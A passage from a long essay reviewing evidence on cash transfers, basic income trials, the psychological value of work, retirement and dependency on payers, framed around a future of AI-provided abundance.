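*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that Kenyan recipients lost the extra income from their new non-farm businesses when the pandemic arrived in 2020. They still had slightly less hunger, sickness and depression than people in villages that received no transfers. Starting businesses had exposed recipients to a new kind of loss, and the transfers helped them through it.

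Evidence from many programmes suggests that the two-year stream may have worked better than the table shows. Crosta and colleagues summarised their meta-analysis for Ideas for India in 2025. While a stream of payments continues, people mostly spend it, put some aside in cash and show no clear increase in total assets. After it ends, assets are higher by about $26 for every $100 paid, compared with $22 for a lump sum. People apparently save during the programme and invest afterwards. The Kenyan survey took place just before the two-year group's last payments, so some of those households may have opened shops later.

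The same summary finds that continuing streams improve food security, psychological wellbeing and school attendance more than lump sums do. It also finds that the benefits of lump sums and completed streams fade over time, while those of continuing streams grow. A lump sum's advantage in starting businesses may therefore not last, although few of the studies follow people for more than four years.

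Many poor households would choose a lump sum over a stream of payments. Banerjee and colleagues cite an earlier GiveDirectly programme in Kenya in which most recipients did so when the two were of equal value. A trial in Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021), showed recipients a menu that offered twelve monthly payments or the same total at once, in whichever month of the year they preferred. A farmer could ask for the money at planting time. Such a menu costs the provider little and gives recipients an option that neither form provides alone.

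It also matters who receives the payment. In Kenya each adult received a separate payment, so a woman who left her husband would keep hers, which a household payment of the same size would not allow. Adding advice to a household payment can have mixed results. NPR's *Needy couples got cash and a spending plan* (2026) reports that joint financial planning increased the benefits of cash aid for couples in Liberia but had an unexpected bad consequence for some families.

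### Removing the conditions

Most trials of unconditional cash give people money they wouldn't otherwise have had, so they can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the lack of conditions. Finland's trial came closer. In 2017 and 2018 its social insurance agency, Kela, paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 randomly chosen recipients of basic unemployment benefits. The payment was about as large as the benefit it replaced, but people got it without having to prove they were looking for work, and they kept it if they found a job. Kela made participation compulsory, so the results don't depend on who volunteered.

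Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen (2022) found no significant effect on employment in the first year. Employment should have fallen if people work only because an official checks on them. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for other unemployed people, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

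Recipients also seemed to feel better. Olli Kangas and colleagues, who evaluated the experiment, reported in 2020 that recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. Recipients also trusted other people and public institutions more and were more confident about their own futures. But only 31% of the recipients and 20% of the controls contacted answered the survey. If contented recipients were more willing to respond, the measured gap would be larger than the real one.

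The experiment dropped the checks and also let people keep the money if they found work, so it can't confirm the common claim among supporters of basic income that being trusted produced these results. An unemployed carpenter who took a job would normally have lost most or all of his benefit, but in the experiment he kept 560 euros a month on top of his wages. That gave him a stronger reason to work, which could have hidden a fall in effort caused by dropping the checks. It could also explain some of his new confidence. To isolate the effect of trust, an experiment would have to drop the checks for one group and leave its other benefit rules unchanged.

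### Changing only the message

*Toward a Science of Delivering Aid with Dignity* (Catherine Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 565 people in poor settlements of Nairobi received the same small one-off payment with one of three messages. One message presented the money as help for people in poverty, another as a way for individuals to pursue their own goals, and the third as a way for people to support their families and communities. Participants then chose between videos that taught business skills and videos meant only to entertain.

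Both empowerment messages made people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful about moving up in the world. Only the community message clearly led more people to choose the business videos, and only that message reduced the stigma of taking aid. So a few sentences changed how much control people felt they had without changing what they could afford.

The experiment measured these effects within a single session, and a recorded message is unlikely to change someone's career. Programmes that label cash as being for children offer a longer test. According to Ideas for India, the label is associated with more overall spending and better food security, but not with more schooling or better growth for the children.

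Counting the choice of a business video as a success is also awkward. The message was meant to support people's own goals, and someone who had worked a twelve-hour day might reasonably prefer a comedy. A provider that chooses respectful words because they make recipients more industrious is still steering them. Thomas and colleagues partly answer this worry. They asked local people to predict which message would motivate their neighbours most, and the predicted ranking was correct, so a provider could leave the wording to the community.

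### A recipient who quits to rest

Suppose Maria, a 27-year-old who works nights in a warehouse outside Dallas, starts to receive $1,000 a month and quits her job eight months later. She sleeps late, watches television and visits her sister. She isn't studying or looking for another job. People who want to protect self-reliance worry about roughly this kind of case, and the American results make it realistic.

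If we judge the payment by Maria's options, it helped her before she did anything, because she could now afford to leave her job. Leaving doesn't in itself take away an option, and whether she has fewer later depends on her trade. If the warehouse is always hiring, she can return whenever she likes. If employers distrust a year's gap on an application, she may have fewer choices at 29 than if she had stayed.

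Only Maria can say whether she feels in control. Now that no manager sets her hours, she might feel in control for the first time in years, or she might feel adrift by the second month. But her answer is poor evidence about her options, because she could feel entirely free while her chances of getting back into work are shrinking.

The third test depends on what she set out to do, which an observer couldn't tell from seeing her on the sofa. She is carrying out her plan if she was exhausted and wanted six months of proper sleep, but not if she quit to train as a dental assistant and hasn't opened the application form.

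Some recipients who worked less may have needed the rest because they were ill. Vivalt and colleagues found that 28% of controls reported a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do, and that the share was 4.2 percentage points higher among recipients. The difference was no longer significant by the last survey. Perhaps the money paid for doctor's visits that led to a diagnosis and then treatment. The researchers also suggest that people who had stopped working may have described themselves as disabled because that was easier to explain.

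A benevolent provider that sees only Maria's resignation can therefore infer only that, with $1,000 a month, she preferred no job to that job at those hours. It can't infer that she dislikes work in general, since she might have stayed for a day shift of 25 hours a week. If it responded by cutting the payment, it would reduce her options in order to fix a problem she may not have.

It would learn more by asking her what she wants from the break, and asking again a few months later. If she says she still plans to train, the Kenyan results suggest offering the next year's money in one payment so that she can pay the fees. If she says she is resting and wants to keep resting, all three kinds of agency may be intact, and any remaining objection is about what makes a life go well.

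Maria may still come to regret the break. There is little evidence on this, because researchers rarely follow recipients for decades. One exception is *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018), in which David Price and Jae Song traced participants in a 1970s randomised cash experiment in Seattle and Denver about forty years later. Recipients went on to earn less than the control group, mainly between the ages of 50 and 60. But unlike Maria's payments, theirs shrank as they earned more, and earnings records can't show whether anyone regretted working less.

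## What work provides besides income

A payment of $1,000 a month can replace the wages from a night job in a warehouse, but not the other things the job provided. Someone who quits may later miss parts of the job that she never valued at the time. Her shifts set her sleep schedule and put her among people outside her family, and the job gave her an answer when a stranger asked what she did.

Some critics of basic income argue that cash can't replace work because jobs provide several things besides pay that people need to stay mentally well. People who lose a job lose those things too, so replacing their wage would undo only part of the harm, and a larger payment wouldn't undo the rest. If these critics are right, many people could still be miserable even if AI systems made everyone rich.

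### Two explanations of why unemployment hurts

The argument that work provides more than income goes back to a study of Marienthal, an Austrian settlement that depended on a single textile factory. The factory closed during the Great Depression, and most residents lost their jobs. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues, who published the study in 1933, called the residents' new free time a "tragic gift". Residents borrowed fewer library books than before, and many found it hard to say how they had spent the day.

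Jahoda later turned these observations into a general theory. She called pay the manifest benefit of work, because it is the reason people give for having a job. She also listed five latent benefits, which people get from a job without intending to. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Time structure: working hours divide up the day, the week and the year.
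- Social contact: a job regularly brings people together with others outside their family.
- Collective purpose: people feel useful because they contribute to something larger than themselves.
- Status: other people respect almost any job more than unemployment.
- Activity: an employer's demands get people moving who would otherwise tend to be idle.

Jahoda accepted that hobbies and voluntary work provide some of these benefits, but she thought that only employment provides enough of them, regularly enough.

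Fryer (1986), in *Employment deprivation and personal agency during unemployment*, attributed most of the psychological damage of unemployment to lost income, because it takes away people's control over their future. Someone who can't be sure of next month's rent can't plan a course, a holiday or a move to another city.

Suppose a factory lays off a 45-year-old welder but keeps paying his full wage for life. Jahoda would still expect him to decline, because he has lost his routine, his workmates and his standing, whereas Fryer would expect him to recover once he trusted the payments to continue. AI-provided abundance would put many people in the welder's position, but researchers rarely observe this situation because people who lose a job nearly always lose pay too.

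Surveys suggest that both Jahoda and Fryer were partly right. *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 sources covering 69,723 people and found that employed people had more of every benefit. People with more of each benefit were less distressed and more satisfied with their lives, and money was especially strongly linked to life satisfaction. Paul and colleagues found that money and each of the five latent benefits predicted mental health even with the others held constant, and that together the six explained 19% of the variation in mental health between people. These are correlations, though. A depressed man may stop seeing his friends and lose track of the days, so a lack of structure and contact can be a symptom of poor mental health as well as a cause.

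Factory closures provide better evidence that job loss does harm, because a closing plant dismisses healthy and unhealthy workers alike. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) report in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* that Danish workers who lost their jobs this way were 79% more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later their risk was still 11% higher. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

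But money matters too, roughly as Fryer would predict. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. American workers with savings also coped better than those without, but savings made no such difference in Europe. Within the United States, unemployment raised the risk of suicide less in states with more generous unemployment benefits.

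### An experiment in a refugee camp

The most direct attempt to separate the effects of a job from those of its pay took place in southern Bangladesh, where about 780,000 Rohingya arrived in late 2017, fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) recruited 745 of these refugees, aged 18 to 45, about 30% of them women. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, and only 11% of the participants had worked in the previous month. On a standard screening questionnaire, 78% had at least some signs of depression.

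The researchers drew lots to sort 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, into three groups for eight weeks:

- The 165 people in the control group got 50 taka ($0.60) a week for answering a short weekly survey.
- The 165 people in the cash group got 450 taka ($5.30) a week for answering the same survey.
- The 415 people in the work group got 150 taka for each day's work and worked about three days a week, so they also earned about 450 taka.

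The researchers estimated that 450 taka a week was enough to at least double what a participant could consume. To earn it, workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, such as napping, cooking or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations wanted to understand refugees' lives better to plan services.

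The table shows how much each group improved compared with the control group, in standard deviations (SD) except for the index. Positive numbers always mean improvement, so a positive number for depression means less depression.

| Outcome | Paid work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Social contact | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | -0.09 |
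| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Index of all seven | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Work improved the overall index far more than cash did, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of cash alone was indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, a year of weekly counselling and education sessions for refugee mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 SD. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which a wish to please the researchers couldn't easily explain.

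The main exception was life satisfaction, which cash raised nearly as much as work did. The money seems to have led refugees to judge their lives more favourably without making them less depressed. This fits the strong link Aitken and colleagues found between money and life satisfaction.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers another week of work and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. A random draw then set the wage, so people had no reason to ask for more than they wanted. About 70% said they would work for nothing, although the published abstract by Hussam and colleagues gives 66%. The researchers then offered these workers 200 taka, almost half a week's wages, to answer a brief survey instead. Most still chose the unpaid work, so about 55% of all the workers turned down money to keep the job for another week.

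Some participants may have hoped that working for free would lead to a paid job, since aid organisations provide most of the jobs in the camps. The researchers told them there would be no more work. They had also given half the participants a certificate that could help with job applications, but it didn't improve workers' wellbeing. Six weeks later, former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or expect one.

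The refugees' situation was still very different from the laid-off welder's. They had very little else to do, while he could join a choir or restore motorbikes. The payments lasted eight weeks, too short for anyone to plan a different life around them, as Fryer thought money allows people to do. The cash group also received its money as a fee for surveys, so the experiment was closer to comparing a real job with a token one than comparing a job with a gift.

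Most of the extra benefit of work over cash was among men. Work reduced men's depression by 0.28 SD, while cash didn't reduce it. Women benefited about equally from the two, with reductions of 0.12 SD from work and 0.09 SD from cash. The experiment included so few women that this difference between men and women could be due to chance. If it is real, it may reflect what the community expects of husbands more than a need everyone has.

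### Work that nobody needs done

Under AI-provided abundance, people could still have jobs, but machines could do nearly all of them better. It therefore matters whether the refugees benefited because the work was useful, because they believed it was useful, or simply because someone had given them a job.

Hussam and colleagues tested why work helped and mostly ruled out large effects from the obvious explanations. Workers who received a calendar of their shifts in advance did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, which is weak evidence against the idea that work helped by structuring their time. Workers had more conversations, but the increase came on their days off. They also felt slightly more valuable to their community, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how valuable they felt to their families. Feeling valuable to their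 families was the most promising explanation. Men who worked rated themselves as more valuable to their families, while men who got cash, if anything, rated themselves as less valuable.

The hours of work themselves seem to have mattered too. Workers rated their wellbeing about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since their last shift, so having a job wasn't enough to sustain their wellbeing between shifts.

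Hussam and colleagues point out that participants could have organised a similar activity on their own. Nobody did, presumably because counting napping neighbours is not enjoyable in itself. The job apparently gained its value from an employer who asked for it and cared whether it was done properly. This is encouraging for abundance, since an AI could easily act as that employer by handing out picture sheets to anyone who wanted them, checking for mistakes and paying people for the work.

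The refugees in the camp experiment believed that their tallies would help someone. An AI employer could get the same information from a camera in a second, and a benevolent one presumably shouldn't lie about that. The experiment can't show whether the work would still benefit people who knew their tallies weren't needed. To find out, researchers could tell half of the workers that aid organisations would use their tally sheets and the other half that the sheets would be thrown away.

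In a 2008 study, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, at a rate that fell with each figure. For some students, the experimenter put the finished figures on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each one apart while the student built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2, at the same rates of pay. The figures were useless in both cases, so people apparently didn't need their work to be useful, but they disliked seeing that it was pointless. The study measured how long students kept building, not how they felt after weeks of work.

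### Retirement and the importance of choice

Millions of people already live on a secure income without working, and most of them are retired. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at retirees and other people outside ordinary employment to think about a future in which AI does most jobs. In large American surveys, more than 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. One long-term study found that about 70% of people hardly changed when they retired, about 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and about 5% improved. It found no group that felt permanently worse, but it included only people who survived roughly eight years after retiring.

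Paul and colleagues found that retirees lacked the latent benefits of work, such as structure and status, almost as much as unemployed people did, though retirees were less short of money. If people need those benefits to stay well, as Jahoda argued, retirees should be in much worse shape than they are. People may need less structure and status at 70 than at 40, or the benefits may matter less than some other difference between pensioners and unemployed people.

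Chan and colleagues think the effect of retirement on health depends largely on whether people chose it. Between 20% and 30% of retired workers say they were forced out, for example by illness or a lay-off. These workers report worse physical and mental health than people who retired by choice, even in studies that adjust for income and earlier health. People who retire to pursue an interest or see more of their families avoid the steep decline in mental health that often follows forced retirement.

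The adjustment for health is probably incomplete. A builder forced to retire at 60 by a bad back is also in pain, and rating his health from one to five won't fully separate the effects of the two. Unhappy people may also be more likely to remember their retirement as forced. Still, the pattern appears in several countries and fits the idea that losing control of one's life does harm beyond the loss of any particular activity.

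Voluntary work can replace some of what a job provided. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers have better health, more life satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose, and that some of these benefits appear with just an hour a week. Beyond two hours, the extra gain is small. Two hours is far less than a full-time job, and less than the seven and a half hours a week that helped the refugees. But healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so part of the apparent benefit probably reflects those existing differences.

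Abundance could also reduce the need for volunteers, because much volunteering meets needs that AI could meet. A food bank doesn't need volunteers if nobody is hungry. Visiting a lonely neighbour or coaching a children's football team should last longer, since people may want a human even when a machine is available.

After retirement, people's sense of purpose falls slightly on average, although it often rises among those who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom. Studies that compare countries with different pension ages also find that early retirement causes a decline in memory and other mental abilities. Defenders of giving freely should worry more about this decline than about the satisfaction figures, because people can be content while losing skills they would later want.

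### Whether a basic income is "highly insufficient"

Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material policies such as a universal basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". They give three main reasons: money doesn't supply the latent benefits of work, it may create dependence on whoever provides it, and it doesn't remove the social pressure to have a job.

They reached this conclusion without reviewing any basic income trials. They say they left the trials out because participants generally still work or need to, and because the trials already get plenty of attention in debates about AI. The first reason is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the increase in participants' sense of purpose in the German trial. But evidence about jobless people can't show what a basic income does either, since most of them didn't have one. A laid-off worker on a benefit that shrinks,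 expires or requires weekly proof of job hunting is in a very different position from someone with a guaranteed income.

Including the trials would have complicated the conclusion but not overturned it. The OpenResearch trial found no lasting mental health benefit, which supports the conclusion. But recipients in the German trial had a greater sense of control, which is evidence against the claim that cash neglects agency.

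The review's own evidence on retirees also points the other way. A state pension is close to a basic income for old people, and most people who retire by choice do well on one. A basic income would also give people more of the choice that Chan and colleagues consider important, because someone with a guaranteed income could choose to leave a job at 40 instead of waiting until 66. It wouldn't give that choice to someone who loves their job but is replaced by a machine.

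It is therefore reasonable to call cash "insufficient" for people who lose work they wanted. The word "highly" is harder to justify, because how far cash falls short depends on how strongly a society expects its members to work. Chan and colleagues partly accept this when they write that a basic income might do more good where that expectation is weaker. They also treat the many lottery winners who keep working as evidence that people value work for more than the money, but we can't infer from those winners what people would do if nobody needed their work.

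### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after Jahoda's study, researchers returned to Marienthal, now part of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. More joined a new social enterprise, where they did work such as renovating furniture, looking after public gardens and helping elderly neighbours. Nobody turned the job down, although they could have done so and kept their unemployment benefit.

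For the main test, the researchers matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months earlier. Compared with the people still waiting, the early starters scored 0.11 higher on an index of Jahoda's benefits that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.15 higher on a similar scale of wellbeing. Depression, anxiety and participants' view of their own social status didn't clearly improve.

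The index doesn't measure only the latent benefits, because one of its six parts is financial strain. Financial strain improved most, by 0.20, and accounts for almost a third of the index's total rise. The other five parts improved by 0.09 on average. Social recognition clearly rose and activity probably did, but the gains in time structure, social contact and sense of purpose could each be due to chance. Only 43 people completed this part of the survey, so the trial could easily have missed real effects. In a later policy brief, *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner describe large improvements in all five latent benefits, which is more than this comparison can support.

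The trial also can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the money. The early starters' incomes were about 392 euros a month higher, at 1,280 euros compared with 888. A third group that received an extra 392 euros without a job would have shown how much of the gain in wellbeing came from work. The trial does show that a decent job is better than long-term unemployment on a low benefit, but both Fryer and Jahoda would have expected that.

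One finding fits Fryer's account better. People still waiting for their jobs seemed to have higher wellbeing and status than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, although they had started only a preparatory course and had no wages or workmates yet. Knowing that a job was coming may have helped by itself, as Fryer's emphasis on the future would suggest. The evidence is thin, though, because only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey.

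Kasy, who also worked on the German basic income trial, and Lehner see a role for both policies. They suggest in the brief that a basic income suits most people, who mainly gain freedom and security from it, while a guaranteed job does more for people who have been out of work for a long time. That is plausible for Austria today. Under AI-provided abundance, almost everyone might be out of work for a long time, and the social enterprise would have to find work, such as renovating furniture, that people still wanted humans to do.

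### Whether the norm to work would fade

Jobless people may suffer mainly because the people around them think able-bodied adults should work. Researchers call this expectation the norm to work. If it causes most of the harm, people don't need employment as such, and the harm could disappear in a society where few people worked.

The best evidence comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went straight from unemployment to a pension. Chan and colleagues report that these retirees' life satisfaction rose significantly, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. These people gained no workmates, timetable or shared purpose, but they could now call themselves retired.

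Retirement could also make unemployed people happier because the same income becomes more secure and comes with fewer demands, even if nobody had ever looked down on them. An unemployed German has to look for work and can lose benefits for failing to do so, while a pension continues for life without that requirement.

There is also more direct evidence that the norm to work matters. In Britain, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment harmed people's wellbeing less if their partner, other adults in their household or many people in their region were also out of work. This is surprising on purely financial grounds, because a jobless couple is usually poorer than a couple with one wage, and jobs are harder to find where many people are looking for them. Unemployment also harms wellbeing more in countries with a stronger norm to work, and harms men more than women. As with the refugees, men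 may suffer more because others expect them to earn.

But being surrounded by other unemployed people may not be enough to remove the harm. Most residents of Marienthal were unemployed together and still sank into apathy, though their desperate poverty may have contributed. Hardly anyone in the refugee camp had a job, yet a part-time one still helped. And although high local unemployment seems to reduce the harm to wellbeing, Chan and colleagues note that job loss raises mortality more in such places.

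One reply is that norms outlast the conditions that produced them. Nearly three-quarters of the refugees had worked in Myanmar, and the men had grown up expecting to support a family, an expectation that two years of enforced idleness in a camp wouldn't erase. Norms can last much longer than that. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) found that societies whose ancestors farmed with the plough, which favoured male strength, still have fewer women in paid work. The pattern holds even among the children of immigrants from those societies who grew up in other countries.

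AI is also unlikely to replace everyone at once. If it displaces accountants ten years before nurses, the accountants will spend those years among people who still go to work and ask them what they do. Chan and colleagues expect the norm of working to persist during such a transition. They cite an American poll in which 67% of people said jobs are necessary for purpose and dignity. A universal payment would at least spare the accountants the shame of claiming a benefit meant for people in trouble, but their neighbours would still know they had no job.

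Governments could try to weaken the norm by lowering the pension age as machines took over more work. Someone who stopped working at 55 would be an early retiree rather than a failed job seeker. This might work well for people who had had a career, because many societies regard retirement as earned. It would probably not help a 22-year-old who had never had the chance to earn retirement.

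## Dependency on payments and on whoever pays

Critics of basic income would call a 22-year-old who has never had a job, and who lives on a payment funded by AI companies, dependent. That word can mean at least four things:

- She works less than she otherwise would.
- She has lost skill or motivation, so she would now cope worse without the money than if she had never had it.
- She needs the next payment.
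- She is subject to the will of whoever pays her.

Not working, needing the payments, and being under the payer's control can each occur without the others. A retired teacher with a guaranteed annuity doesn't work and needs every payment, but her insurer can't tell her how to live. An engineer whose visa ties him to one employer works 60 hours a week and maintains his skills, but he can't risk annoying his boss.

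In the trials, people worked moderately less in rich countries and no less in poorer ones, which largely answers the question about work. The trials provide much less evidence on the other three claims, which matter more for AI-provided abundance.

### How arguments slip between the four claims

AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) is a November commentary by Joshua Bandoch and Kevin Corinth, who also co-wrote the review of American pilots. National Review also ran it, as *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Corinth, 2026). The summary there lists weaker work incentives, trillions of dollars in yearly costs, renewed inflation and less upward mobility as risks. Decent evidence supports the warning about work, but a four-point fall in employment doesn't show that people can no longer look after themselves, which is how readers will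 probably understand "breeds dependence".

AEI's *UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense* quotes Corinth's argument that short trials probably understate how much a permanent national payment would reduce employment. That is plausible, but it concerns how much people would work, not whether those who stopped could start again.

Other critics use "dependence" to express a different worry. Richards (2026), in *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, writes that supporters "promise liberation but would deliver dependence", and objects to "ease at the cost of agency". That is mainly a claim about motivation and character. The Blaze's *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion* predicts "passive recipients governed by the people who control the payments", which combines lost motivation with subjection, though either can occur without the other.

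Supporters of basic income also make a mistake when they overlook the power of whoever pays it. Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, calls it "the power to say no" in *AI Automation and the Urgent Case for Universal Basic Income*. He argues that work isn't fully voluntary if the alternative is to starve, so a secure income would force employers to attract staff instead of relying on their desperation. His *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI* answers a critic in The Guardian similarly and describes the payment as a stable floor that protects work, wages and democracy. This is a good reply to worries about employers' power, but it doesn't help against a government or company that controls the payments.

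### What happens to skill and motivation when the money stops

If free money erodes people's abilities, former recipients should end up worse off than similar people who never received any. To test this, researchers have to keep tracking both groups after the last payment, and few do.

Crosta and colleagues tested what they call "dependency" theories and concluded from the rise in employment and income in poorer countries that cash does not "demotivate" recipients. They also cite a review by David Evans and Anna Popova (2017), which found no sign that recipients spend more on temptations such as alcohol and tobacco. These findings count against the idea that poor people give up when they receive money. They test loss of skill less directly, since many of the programmes were still paying when researchers measured the results. After programmes ended, gains in household spending faded modestly,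 gains in assets did not fade, and former recipients had not fallen behind.

A longer follow-up comes from northern Uganda. In 2008 the government invited groups of young adults to apply for grants to learn a trade, such as tailoring or carpentry, and set up in it. It chose winners by lottery from 535 eligible groups and gave them about $400 per member, roughly a year's income, without supervising how they spent it. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that after four years the winners earned 38% more than the control group and worked longer hours. Their 2020 study found that after nine years the gap in earnings had closed. The winners' businesses had stopped growing, and the control group had caught up through small businesses and casual labour.

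This disappointed people who had hoped that one grant would lift someone out of poverty for good, but it doesn't support the dependency claim either. The winners still owned more and were more likely to practise a skilled trade, and they had not fallen behind in earnings. The programme is a limited test of dependency, mainly because nobody could get used to living on a single grant, and because applicants had to submit a business plan, so it attracted people who wanted to work.

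Some programmes give very poor households more than cash. The "graduation" approach, which the Bangladeshi charity BRAC developed, usually combines a productive asset such as a cow or some goats with training, regular visits from a coach and a small food allowance. The support ends within about two years. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Garima Sharma (2021) followed households in West Bengal for ten years. Recipients spent and earned more than households outside the programme, partly because they had moved into better-paid work, often by migrating. The gap grew for seven years and was still there at ten, which suggests that recipients had not come to depend on the coach and the allowance.

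Results elsewhere were weaker. In Ethiopia the gains had faded by the seventh year, and in Honduras many of the chickens that households received fell ill and died. The Honduras result shows that a provider who chooses what to give can choose badly, but it doesn't show that help made people less capable.

Some evidence points the other way. Decades after the Seattle and Denver experiment of the 1970s, recipients earned less than the control group. In Norway, Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad (2014) compared families whose disability claims went more or less by chance to lenient or strict appeal judges. When a parent won the benefit because of a lenient judge, the adult children became about six percentage points more likely to claim it within five years. Perhaps they had learned how to apply, or had come to see a life on benefits as normal.

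But both programmes penalised work. The Seattle and Denver payments shrank as people earned more, and a disability benefit goes to people because they can't work much. An American programme that paid poor mothers in the early twentieth century had better effects on the next generation. Anna Aizer and colleagues (2016) found that sons of accepted applicants lived about a year longer, stayed in school longer and earned more as young men than sons of rejected applicants.

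So there is fairly good evidence that modest or temporary payments, with no penalty for working, don't leave people less able to cope. That evidence doesn't cover the 22-year-old, because almost everyone in these studies kept working in some form. A nurse who spends fifteen years away from a hospital will forget things whether or not anyone paid her to leave, and she would discover how much if the payments stopped.

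### Needing the next payment

Payments can leave people more or less vulnerable to losing them, depending on how they use the money. OpenResearch recipients took on higher rents and debts, while German recipients built up savings. If a woman moves to a flat that costs $300 more a month, she is worse off when the payments stop than if she had never moved, at least until she can leave. Had she saved a year's rent instead, she would be better off than before the payments began.

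Ontario provided an unplanned example when it cancelled a three-year pilot early. In 2017 the Canadian province began paying about 4,000 people on low incomes in Hamilton, Thunder Bay, Lindsay and nearby areas. A single person could get up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned. During the 2018 election campaign, the Progressive Conservatives indicated that they would let the pilot finish. They won in June, announced its cancellation at the end of July, and made the last payments in March 2019.

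By then some participants had signed leases or enrolled in courses that they could no longer afford. The government cancelled the evaluation along with the payments, so nobody compared participants with a control group, and we don't know how many ended up worse off than if the pilot had never begun. Most of what we do know comes from interviews and a survey by researchers at McMaster University. The promise of three years of payments also gave participants little protection. A court refused in 2019 to overturn the cancellation, and a judge did not allow a class action for breach of contract to go ahead until 2024.

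The American foreign aid cuts of 2025 were far larger. President Trump paused most foreign aid on his first day in office, and by March the administration said it had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by USAID, the main US aid agency. The agency closed in July. Some of these programmes supplied HIV drugs, which patients must take every day because the virus usually returns within weeks if they stop.

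Needing the next payment can simply mean that the payment does a great deal of good. An HIV patient badly needs her next delivery of drugs, but the drugs haven't weakened her, and without them she might have died years ago. This dependence becomes a concern when the supply is insecure or has displaced something that would have served as a backup. Both happened to some extent with HIV treatment. In several African countries, foreign donors paid for most of the HIV programme, so health ministries had no budget ready to take over.

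Caitlin Tulloch, research director at the cash charity GiveDirectly, drew a slightly more hopeful lesson at a panel discussion in October 2025. She said foreign aid had shrunk dramatically but had proved hard to end altogether, because of bipartisan support and legal obstacles. She worried that private companies holding wealth would face no such constraints. That matters for AI-provided abundance, because the sums would be larger and harder to replace. A household that loses $1,000 a month can look for extra shifts, but there would be none if machines did all the work.

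### Living at someone's mercy

Even a payment that never stops can give the payer power. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of this kind of power in *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, at its own discretion and without having to answer to the person affected. This is true even if it never interferes. An enslaved man with a kind master may spend his days much as he pleases, but he is still dominated because he can do so only while the master allows it, and he would be wise to keep the master in a good mood.

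On this view, interference and domination are different problems. A tax office interferes with people all the time, but it doesn't dominate them if the law limits what it can do, they can challenge its decisions in court, and they can vote out the politicians who wrote the rules.

Some philosophers who share Pettit's view favour a basic income for this reason. If it is large enough to live on, no official has to decide whether people deserve help, and they depend less on a boss or a husband. A wife who can afford to leave, for example, is harder to bully. Cash trials give this some support. Ana Maria Buller and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of cash programmes in poorer countries and found that most reported less violence by women's partners.

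No cash trial measures whether the same payment makes her subject to the payer. Researchers can ask people how free they feel, but a contented slave would say she feels free. Comparing recipients with controls doesn't help much either, because recipients both have the money and depend on the payer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The payers in these trials also followed fixed rules and had little to gain from controlling anyone.

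A trial could test this more directly by paying two groups the same amount, one under a contract that a court would enforce and the other through a donor who could stop at any time without giving a reason. If people in the second group were slower to criticise the donor, the researchers would have found an effect of domination. They could identify the domination itself from the terms of the payment, without a survey.

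### Gulf citizens and dependent spouses

Because there were no trials to draw on, Chan and colleagues looked at people who already depend on a single provider. In 2001, most of the Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads, and many young people preferred to stay unemployed until one came up. Public employees in Arab countries also report being happier than private-sector employees.

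After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many would accept these jobs only for higher wages than private firms wanted to pay. When states also cut subsidies on necessities and people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression. Chan and colleagues treat this as a warning about a whole society depending on one provider.

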